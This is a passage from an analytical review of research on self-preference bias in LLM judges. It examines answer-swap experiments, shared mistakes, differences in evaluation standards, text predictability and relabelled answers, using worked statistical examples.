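Entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. On questions that a judge had failed, its average entropy was about the same whether it was judging its own answer or a substitute from another model. The two averages had a correlation of 0.85 across judges and tasks. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty, rather than self-preference, drives much of the voting.

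This evidence is weaker than it looks, because entropy does not depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gave its own wrong answers 70% and other models' wrong answers 30% would have an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, despite a 40-point bias. The correlation shows that some judges are more decisive than others, both about their own answers and about other models' answers.

The results for step-by-step reasoning are more informative. Chen and colleagues had found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the swap with reasoning, and call its benefits inconsistent. The table gives the excess in points, with and without reasoning:

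| Judge | Maths, verdict only | Maths, reasoning first | Knowledge, verdict only | Knowledge, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 |

On knowledge questions, four of the five judges gave their own wrong answers more support after reasoning, but their support for the substitutes rose by more. Reasoning therefore made these four worse at judging the questions they had failed but less partial to their own answers. The excess support for their own answers fell for all five judges on knowledge questions and for four of the five on code.

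On maths, the excess rose for three judges, and for Qwen2.5-14B it went from slightly negative to 18 points. This may be because a judge that works through a problem again repeats its mistake and is then more convinced by the answer that contains it. The two conditions also covered different numbers of cases (24 and 102 for Qwen2.5-32B on maths), so some of the changes may come from the choice of cases.

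### When a judge repeats its mistake

The main difficulty with comparing a judge's own wrong answers with another model's is that the judge may make the same mistake when grading as it did when answering. This can lead it to rate its own wrong answers much higher than the other model's, even when it doesn't know who wrote any of them.

Suppose a judge answered B to a question whose right answer is A. When it solves the question again to grade the answers, it gets B 60% of the time, A 20%, and C and D 10% each. It votes for whichever answer matches its new solution, and splits its vote evenly if neither does. Against a rival that answered A, its own answer gets 60% plus half of the 20% for C and D, which makes 70%. Against the same rival, a substitute that answered C gets 10% plus half of the 70% for B and D, which makes 45%. The excess is 25 points, more than for any judge in the table above,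 even though the judge would treat a B from any model the same way.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. In the example, both versions would then get 70% and the excess would be zero. They also ran a separate check using only the two models whose accuracy was closest to the judge's. These are the three judges with the largest excess when the substitutes had the same wrong answer, averaged over maths, knowledge and code, with standard errors after the ± sign:

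| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two models closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |

(These averages do not match the main results exactly, so they are best compared only with each other.)

All three judges still preferred their own version when both responses gave the same wrong answer. The other eight judges had an excess of zero or less. Agreement on the final answer cannot explain these three judges' whole preference. It may explain about a third of it in Qwen2.5-72B, whose excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points.

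But two solutions with the same final answer can still differ in their reasoning. If a judge misreads a question, its own explanation will contain that misreading, while another model may have reached the same option through different reasoning. The judge would then find its own explanation more convincing, but not because it is its own. The check also keeps only questions where at least two models made the same mistake, which may be why Llama 3.3 70B's excess tripled.

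The results agree in general direction across the three ways of choosing substitutes, but not in size, though Roytburg and colleagues consider them consistent. When the substitutes are the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, only Qwen2.5-72B's excess is clearly above zero, and only by about two standard errors. The standard errors are larger in this comparison, so it could have missed a moderate preference in the other two judges.

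Mistakes that many models share have the opposite effect, because they make the substitutes as convincing to the judge as its own answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives an idea of how common such mistakes may be. It compares three LLM judges with Jev, a decision model designed to do the same job. On 84 cases where Jev was confident but wrong according to human labels, the LLM judges gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. Human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable opinions.

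### What a rational judge would make of a second attempt

Repeating a mistake while grading can involve an error in reasoning, even though it isn't self-directed bias. When a judge solves a question a second time and gets the same answer, that is evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence than agreement from an independent solver. A rational judge would give it less weight.

Suppose the invented model that gets 70% of questions right solves each question twice, repeating a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. When its two answers match, it should be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) = 78% sure they are right. If an independent solver would also match its right answers 90% of the time, but its wrong answers only 10% of the time, agreement from that solver would justify 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 95% confidence. A judge that treats its own second attempt as independent will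 therefore be 95% sure when it should be 78% sure.

Votes alone don't show whether a judge makes this error, because the best vote is for its own answer at either 78% or 95%. The vote probabilities that Roytburg and colleagues measured could reflect the difference, but only if they express beliefs, and nobody has shown that they do. A direct test would measure how often each judge repeats its wrong answers when it solves the questions several times, then compare its confidence with what that rate justifies.

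### Few failures and many tests

Strong models fail few questions, so their results depend on few cases. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on maths comes from 20 cases, while Llama 3.2 3B has 144. The questions a strong model fails are also unusual, and some may have a mistake in the answer key. If Qwen's "wrong" answer was actually right and the substitutes' answers were wrong, Qwen would be correct to prefer its own, but that preference would count as bias. With only 20 cases, two or three such questions could noticeably change the result.

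The number of tests is less of a problem. Eleven judges and three tasks with an answer key make 33 tests. If no judge preferred its own wrong answers, one or two tests would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Sixteen were: two on maths, seven on knowledge and seven on code. Ten would survive a strict correction that divides the 5% by the number of tests. The tests are not independent, because they share questions and substitutes, but chance is a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole.

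Significance also says little about size. Llama 3.1 8B's excess on code was significant at the 5% level, but it was only one point.

### What a negative result means

GPT-4 gave its own worse news summaries 49% of the vote and the substitutes 67%. The substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, and may have been better summaries, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself. Roytburg and colleagues matched summaries only by whether they lost to the same rival, so one could have lost narrowly and the other badly. They acknowledge that this makes the control less certain where quality is a matter of degree.

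Answers can differ in this way even when the questions have an answer key. On knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 3B gave 31% of the vote to other models' wrong answers and 19% to its own. A small model's wrong answer may come with a muddled explanation, and a larger model's with a convincing one. If poor writing lowers the vote for a judge's own answers by 15 points and self-preference raises it by 5, the measured excess will be −10, which hides the self-preference.

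A result near zero could also mean that the judge's preference extends to the substitutes. If the judge favors a writing style that most models share, it will give all of them the same undeserved support, and the subtraction will remove that support. Roytburg and colleagues partly checked for this by leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family, and the results hardly changed. That rules out a strong family preference on average, but not a preference for a style shared by models from different developers.

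When the result is negative or near zero, a judge's votes for its own wrong answers are therefore not evidence of self-preference, though the judge may still have one. The 10.4% figure has the same limitation because negative results cancel out some of the positive ones.

### Evidence from newer models

Most judges in this study are from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has reported the same swap for GPT-5 or later models. The nearest evidence is a coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues, who matched solutions by how hard they were to judge, but not by the exact problem.

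Even this looser matching made a large difference for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Overall, it was six times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the solution was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, but the ratio fell to 1.1 among the solutions hardest to judge. GPT-5's ratio in that group was still about 14, which makes GPT-5 a strong candidate for a real excess, unless it was repeating its own misreadings.

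Self-preference may be small when the criteria are simple. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program can check, and found little or no self-preference.

### Where the remaining preference could come from

The swap removes the effects of poor judging that are the same for every author, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a distrust of weak rivals. The remaining effect could still come from any of the four sources of overrating.

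A judge might prefer its own wrong answer to another model's because it is reasoning soundly from limited information. If it honestly believes the answer is B, it will prefer a response that argues for B. It could also be processing information poorly, by repeating a mistake or treating its second attempt as independent evidence. The check with identical wrong answers suggests that neither explanation is enough for the three strongest cases, unless the judges were also repeating the details of their reasoning.

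Taste may well explain the results on the knowledge questions. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have given models a preference for certain ways of persuading, which would affect how they write and judge explanations. Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment also suggests that wording plays a part.

The judges were not told which model wrote each answer, so a judge could show self-directed bias only if it recognised its own work. Roytburg and colleagues did not test whether their judges could do this.

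*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses "bias" only for cases where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict while the quality of the answers stays fixed. Replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's does not meet that condition, because it changes the style, the reasoning and often the answer itself, as well as the author.

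## Self-preference where quality depends on standards

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. Two sensible readers can disagree about which of two emails or travel plans is better because they care about different things. A model acting as a judge can therefore prefer its own answer every time without making a mistake, if its training taught it to write to the same standards it judges by.

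Economists first worked out this idea for people. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, treat an ability such as driving as a combination of skills. People disagree about how much each skill matters. A city driver may care most about parking, while a driver from a cold region may care most about control on ice. People practise the skills they consider important and compare themselves with others using their own weighting.

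### Two drivers with 100 hours of practice

Suppose that practice has diminishing returns, so a driver's ability is a weighted sum of square roots:

ability = a × √(hours of parking practice) + b × √(hours of ice practice)

The city driver gives parking a weight of 2 and ice a weight of 1, and the northern driver does the reverse. Each has 100 hours to practise. With square roots, the best plan divides the hours in proportion to the squares of the weights. The city driver therefore spends 80 hours on parking and 20 on ice, and the northern driver spends 20 on parking and 80 on ice.

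| Weights used | City driver's ability | Northern driver's ability |
|---|---|---|
| City driver's | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Northern driver's | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Equal weights of 1 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

Each driver is better by their own standard, and someone who values both skills equally would rate the two drivers the same. The northern driver would need 156 hours of practice to match the city driver by the city driver's standard.

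If people differ only in their standards, nobody rates anyone else above themselves. The effect is weaker if they also differ in how much they have practised. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds of driver and practice times spread evenly between 0 and 200 hours, each driver rates themselves above everyone of the same kind who has practised less, and above everyone of the other kind who has practised less than 1.56 times as much. As a result, 61% of drivers rank themselves above the median and 20% put themselves in the top tenth.

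Unlike Benoît and Dubra's drivers, these drivers know exactly how skilled everyone is. Their self-ratings can also exceed the limits that apply to rational people who share one scale. At most 20% of such people can place themselves in the top tenth, but if all these drivers had practised for 100 hours, all of them could. More than 20% of Svenson's American drivers placed themselves in the top tenth for safety, but this is evidence of error only if they roughly agreed on what safe driving is.

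Experiments by the psychologist David Dunning and colleagues support the theory. Fewer people rated themselves above the median when they were given a shorter list of attributes that could count towards a trait. Self-ratings also fell when people had to use other people's lists. The theory predicts both results, because a fixed standard leaves less room for disagreement and may not match the skills a person has built up. But people might also choose standards that flatter the skills they already have, which would produce much the same pattern. Santos-Pinto and Sobel also do not explain why people use their own standards when comparing themselves with others.

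### A judge trained to write what it rates highly

The same arithmetic applies to two models that each have 100 words to answer a question. One developer's training rewards explanation twice as heavily as warnings, and the other's does the reverse. If the models write and judge by these standards, each spends 80 words on what its training rewarded more. Each then scores its own answer 22.4 and the other's 17.9, so it picks its own answer every time. A reader who values explanation and warnings equally would rate every pair a tie, so each model would appear to favour itself by 50 percentage points.

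*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives a real example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed items such as blue jeans and blueberries, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, but GPT-3.5 and a human rater preferred GPT-3.5's. Neither answer contains an error. GPT-4's developers had presumably trained it to state its limits, and as a judge it gave credit to the answer that did so.

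Whether such a verdict is a mistake depends on what the judge had to decide. The question "Which answer is better?" leaves the standard open, but "Which answer would this user prefer?" has a factual answer, and a judge that applies its own standards will get some cases wrong. Developers mostly use judges in place of human raters, so they usually mean the second question even when they write the first in the prompt.

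### Outside judges in place of an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to measure answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a third team with a lead author named Chen) uses the majority vote of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself minus the share the outside models award to that judge.

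In one test on general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged their own answers against the other's. Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and outside judges gave Qwen 54.5%. Measured against the outside judges, Qwen underrated itself by about 2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5, although the two models' scores alone would suggest that Qwen was the one favouring itself.

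Smaller models seemed to overrate themselves far more than larger ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the excess was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. However, a judge that votes at random awards itself half the wins, so if it deserves only 5%, it will appear to favour itself by 45 points. This probably explains the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, because that model showed no preference for its own answers in Roytburg and colleagues' swap. The trend with size is therefore better evidence about competence than about self-preference.

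Two of the experiments changed the style or the standards. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, and Llama's excess fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's theory predicts such a drop when standards become more alike, although the training may also have made Llama a more competent judge.

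The theory does not explain why the base model favoured itself, because a base model has only learned to predict text and has not yet been trained to write what it rates highly. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an excess of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Random voting and a preference for predictable text could each account for some of the difference.

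The method assumes that the outside judges' biases are small or cancel out. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked this by having people compare 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The people agreed with the outside judges on 74 pairs, which is modest, since always choosing the larger model would have matched the people on 63. Outside models may also share preferences with the judge they are checking. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

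### Human scores and a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use people as the outside judges. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. A regression divides each model's score into parts:

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self term + family term + error

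Leniency is how generous the judge is to everyone, and sensitivity is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term applies to answers from other models in the same family, such as GPT-3.5 when GPT-4o is judging. In the paper's illustration, sensitivity is 0.8 and the self term is 0.25. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

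The self term was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which judged its own answers especially harshly on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the quality gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families.

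A judge will appear to favour itself if it gives higher scores for a feature that human raters do not care about and its own answers have more of that feature. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this. They added answer length to the regression and found almost no change, but style is much harder to control for.

Random error in the human scores causes a different problem, because it blurs the differences between good and mediocre answers. The raters' agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because most answers got high marks. A judge that distinguishes good answers from mediocre ones more accurately will score the best answers higher than the regression predicts. If the judge wrote those answers, the regression adds the excess to its self term. This could help explain the positive results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative one for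 Llama 3 8B. It explains the positive result for GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, less well. Replacing the human scores with those of models from other families gave similar results, so the raters' errors alone are less likely to have produced the pattern.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to hold quality constant by comparing only answers that are about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

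Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline from pairs of other models' answers, which is how often the judge chose a particular one of the two both times. They found that eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. These are some of the results:

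| Judge | Chose own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) | Correct on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 | 82% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +4 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 | 84% |

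The last column comes from a separate check with pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Llama 3.2 3B did no better than chance on this check, and its verdicts almost always changed with the order of the answers, so its zero doesn't show that it is fair. Of the thirteen judges that were right on at least 80% of these pairs, six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two were close to neutral.

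Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of answer order but not general preferences for style, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. For example, a judge that sees each pair in both orders might always prefer bulleted lists and otherwise pick whichever answer comes first. If all its own answers have bullets and half of everyone else's do, it will choose its own answer both times in 50% of pairs, whenever the other answer has no bullets. When it compares two other models' answers, half the pairs contain exactly one bulleted answer, which is equally likely to be either of the two, so it chooses a given model's answer both times in 25% of pairs. Subtracting this baseline makes the judge appear to favour itself by 25 points, even though it treats every model's bulleted lists the same way.

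The results also depend on how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers. If both overrate Claude's style, they will pair its answers with better ones, and Claude will look too hard on itself when it correctly prefers those. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap within which two answers counted as equal. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality, and the experts' groups agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs. This supports the method on average, but it could still consistently misjudge one model's style.

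If the negative results are real, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models always favour their own work. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's theory allows for such results because it predicts a negative self-image when people's skills do not match their standards. A model could likewise write in one way but give higher ratings to another.

Making the standard explicit reduced self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four of the self-favouring judges choose the better answer on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. The excess fell by 31.5% on average, and by 70% for LongCat. This resembles Dunning's finding that people rate themselves less favourably when they have fewer attributes to choose from.

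### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues propose a more specific taste. They suggest that judges favour text they find predictable, and that a model's own text is simply the most predictable to it. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probabilities p that a model gives to the n tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean the text is less surprising.

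Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other model's. The paper reports the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's self-preference bias. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and a judge whose answers win that often needs strong evidence to vote against itself. Overall, GPT-4 voted for itself 90% of the time, only two points more than people did.

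The test of predictability is more informative. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much more predictable one was to the judge than the other, then compared how often the judge and human voters chose that answer. In four of the six older open models they tested, the judge's choices depended more on predictability than people's did. The later Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. When the researchers separated pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not, four of the six models chose a more predictable answer about equally often in both groups. Every judge's own answers were more predictable to it on average, so a preference for predictable answers would be enough to make it favour its own. The researchers could not get perplexities, the measure of predictability, for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

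Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences between answers in different languages with differences in perplexity and found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Pombal and colleagues found that even among the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge, judges made more mistakes in favour of their own work than of other models', by a ratio of 1.48 for code and 1.03 for health advice. For code, at least, something besides predictability was involved, possibly judges repeating their own mistakes.

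### A taste that models share

If several models both write and judge, researchers can look for self-preference without deciding which texts are best. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used their data to test whether each model had an extra preference for its own descriptions.

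The method accounts for some models writing more appealing text and some judges choosing model-written text more often in general. Suppose model A chooses A's text over a person's 80% of the time and B's text over a person's 70% of the time, while model B does so 70% of the time for A's text and 60% for B's. Both judges choose A's text 10 points more often than B's, and A chooses either model's text 10 points more often than B does. These two differences explain why A's 80% for its own text is the highest figure, so it does not show self-preference. The own-model premium is the average of the two self-ratings minus the average of the other two figures. Both averages are 70%, so the premium is zero.

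Over 21,828 choices, the results were:

| Descriptions | Own-model premium (points) | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a 5-point premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 82% |
| Papers | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 88% |
| Films | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 42% |
| All three | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 97% |

Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain the overall premium by reassigning the five judges to the five writers in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.14). The last column shows the test's statistical power, or how often it would detect a true premium of five points. The test would very probably have detected a premium that large in the combined data, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points. The result for films is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable premium.

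Żatuchin rejects the analysis that makes the overall premium look highly significant. It treats each choice as independent, but the results for particular combinations of writer and judge vary about four times as much as random sampling would predict. Rerunning one combination with the same prompts changed its result by as much as 16 points. Collecting more choices from the same five models would therefore add little certainty, and testing more models would help more.

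The models' shared preference was much larger than any premium. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the data come from Laurito and colleagues and are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

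Studies of other tasks have found a premium. Żatuchin applied the same test to four models that answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a database and one written by a model. The premium for a model's own passages was 15 points. But a model's own passage states what the model already believes, so the model may rely on it because it agrees with the content.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each writer was, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions, which is unlikely to be chance. The adjusted figures measure each preference relative to how much the judges disagreed, so a figure can be high even when the difference in marks is tiny. Some of the preference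 may come from models repeating their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper for a photograph with no beekeeper in it, perhaps because it misread the photograph the same way when writing the caption and when judging it.

### Is a taste for familiar text a bias?

A judge that favors familiar text equally, whoever wrote it, is not biased toward itself, but it may still be making a mistake. Surprising text sometimes contains an error or concerns a subject the judge knows little about, so predictability can be reasonable evidence of quality. Giving predictability more weight than people do is an error if the judge's task is to predict which answer people will prefer. But people could be giving it too little weight if the task is to find the most accurate answer.

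A developer who is ranking models needs to know the cause of self-preference to choose a remedy, even though the judge's own model gains an advantage either way. Hiding who wrote an answer cannot remove a judge's preference for its style. Specifying the standard can help, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and so can combining judges with different preferences. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that it finds especially predictable. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. The panel favoured each model's captions much less than the model itself had, and it agreed with people about as well as the best single judge did.

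Adding models to a panel of judges can correct for preferences on which the models differ, but not for a preference they all share. If researchers used the other four models to judge GPT-4's product descriptions, GPT-4's preference for its own descriptions would look normal. If they used people instead, the same choices would make GPT-4 seem to overrate its own work by at least 41 points. Developers who want to know what people prefer therefore need human ratings.

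## The same answer labelled as the model's own or the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as a transcript, with markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Researchers can write the text of either kind of turn, so they can show a model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's. This changes the answer's apparent source but not its style or content.

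In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with six open-weight models and MMLU's four-option questions. They put each option in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

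All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The table gives averages over the models, with the range across models in brackets:

| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer (points) | Calibration error, own | Calibration error, user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 (7.0 to 31.2) | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 18.1 (1.5 to 35.4) | 60.8 | 42.9 |
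| Phrase | 26.8 (2.5 to 46.1) | 50.1 | 24.0 |

GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model they tested, had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as in which turn contains the answer. One refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", without stating who chose it. The comparison is therefore between the model's own answer and one of unknown origin. This also weakens the argument that the results are evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, because the user in these prompts doesn't claim to believe the answer.

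### Why relabelling improves calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. In their experiment, this cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure.

But the experiment used all four options, and only one in four is right, so calibrated confidence has to average 25%. The models' average confidence in answers labelled as their own was between about 50% and 79%, so almost anything that lowered it would have improved calibration.

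The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, has the same problem. Relabelling lowered it from 0.30 to 0.21 for the probability of "true", from 0.55 to 0.35 for percentages, and from 0.43 to 0.18 for phrases. A model that stated 25% for every option without reading the question would score 0.19 and have no calibration error. In ordinary use, people want to know how confident a model is in its preferred option, which was right 73% of the time on average for these models. A method that lowers confidence in every option could make a model underconfident in its preferred option.

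### When authorship is evidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it assumes it would have answered differently if it had not been confident. This inference can be sound. Suppose the invented model, which gets 70% of questions right, talks to users who get 50% right. If it has no way to check an answer, it should be 70% sure of its own answers and 50% sure of a user's. This 20-point gap is about as large as the gaps in the experiment.

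Now let the model recheck the answer. As before, the recheck comes back clean for 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. For a user's answer with a clean recheck, Bayes' rule gives:

P(right | clean) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

For the model's own answer, the figure was 81%. The table adds a stronger recheck, which comes back clean for 99% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones:

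| Evidence from checking | Own answer | User's answer | Warranted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Weak recheck, clean | 81% | 64% | 16 |
| Weak recheck, fault found | 32% | 17% | 15 |
| Strong recheck, clean | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| Strong recheck, fault found | 2% | 1% | 1 |

Before considering the evidence, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3 if it is the model's and 1 to 1 if it is the user's. Given the same evidence, the odds are therefore always 7/3 times as high for the model's answer. Good evidence pushes both probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where they differ by only a few percentage points.

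Authorship is even weaker evidence that an answer is right if the model can tell what it would have answered. Learning that it chose its favourite option then gives it no new information, but learning that a user chose that option is further evidence for it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the user 50%, and they make independent mistakes, spread evenly over three wrong options. Both are right 35% of the time, and both choose the same wrong option 5% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore right in 0.35 / 0.40 = 88% of cases, compared with 70% for the model's answer alone. A rational model should be more confident in its favourite option when a user proposes it.

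### Four options that add up to more than 100%

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and between about 135% and 243% when each appeared in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident and inconsistent.

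The model rated each of the four options in a separate conversation, and each conversation made it appear to have answered differently, A in one and B in another. A model that is right 70% of the time and has nothing else to go on should be 70% sure in each, for a total of 280%. That total would be inconsistent if the model had rated all four options on the same information, but it had different evidence each time. At most one of the conversations can match what the model would really have answered, so the researchers planted false evidence in at least three of the four.

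The models could also read the questions, which should bring the totals down. Suppose the question alone leads a model to give its favourite option 70% and the others 10% each. It then learns that it chose one of the others, C, on an earlier attempt that was as reliable as its present view. If it treats that attempt as independent evidence:

P(C | chose C) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 44%

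The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Apparent source of the answer | If it is the favourite | If it is one of the other three | Total over four conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer shown | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| The model, right 70% of the time | 94% | 44% | 225% |
| A user, right 50% of the time | 88% | 25% | 163% |

Both totals are within the experiment's ranges, and the average gap is 16 points, similar to the real gap for the probability of "true". The match is a coincidence because the figures are invented, but a model can produce totals far above 100% without favouring itself.

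The calculation favours the models in one respect, because a model's earlier attempt isn't independent evidence. If a model would choose B nearly every time, a transcript in which it chose C should make it doubt that the transcript is genuine. Models only sometimes do this. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of planted answers that went against its usual preferences.

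The highest total, 315%, is harder to justify. Even if the models had believed every planted answer was theirs and ignored the questions, their 73% accuracy would have supported a total of only about 292%. Some of this excess is unrelated to authorship, because totals were also high for answers in the user's message.

### Answers the model really gave

The label "your answer" is true only if the model gave the answer, so a test is fairer when it uses the model's own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may have done this when they repeated the comparison on school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and MMLU questions without the options. They call the answers "self-generated" and specify in the appendix that one answer replaced the list of options. But they do not describe how they produced the answers or state that each model judged only its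 own.

| Task | Extra confidence in own answer (points) | Extra calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 10 to 20 | 8 to 14 |
| Misconceptions | 8 to 11 | 6 to 8 |
| MMLU without options | 8 to 20 | 6 to 18 |

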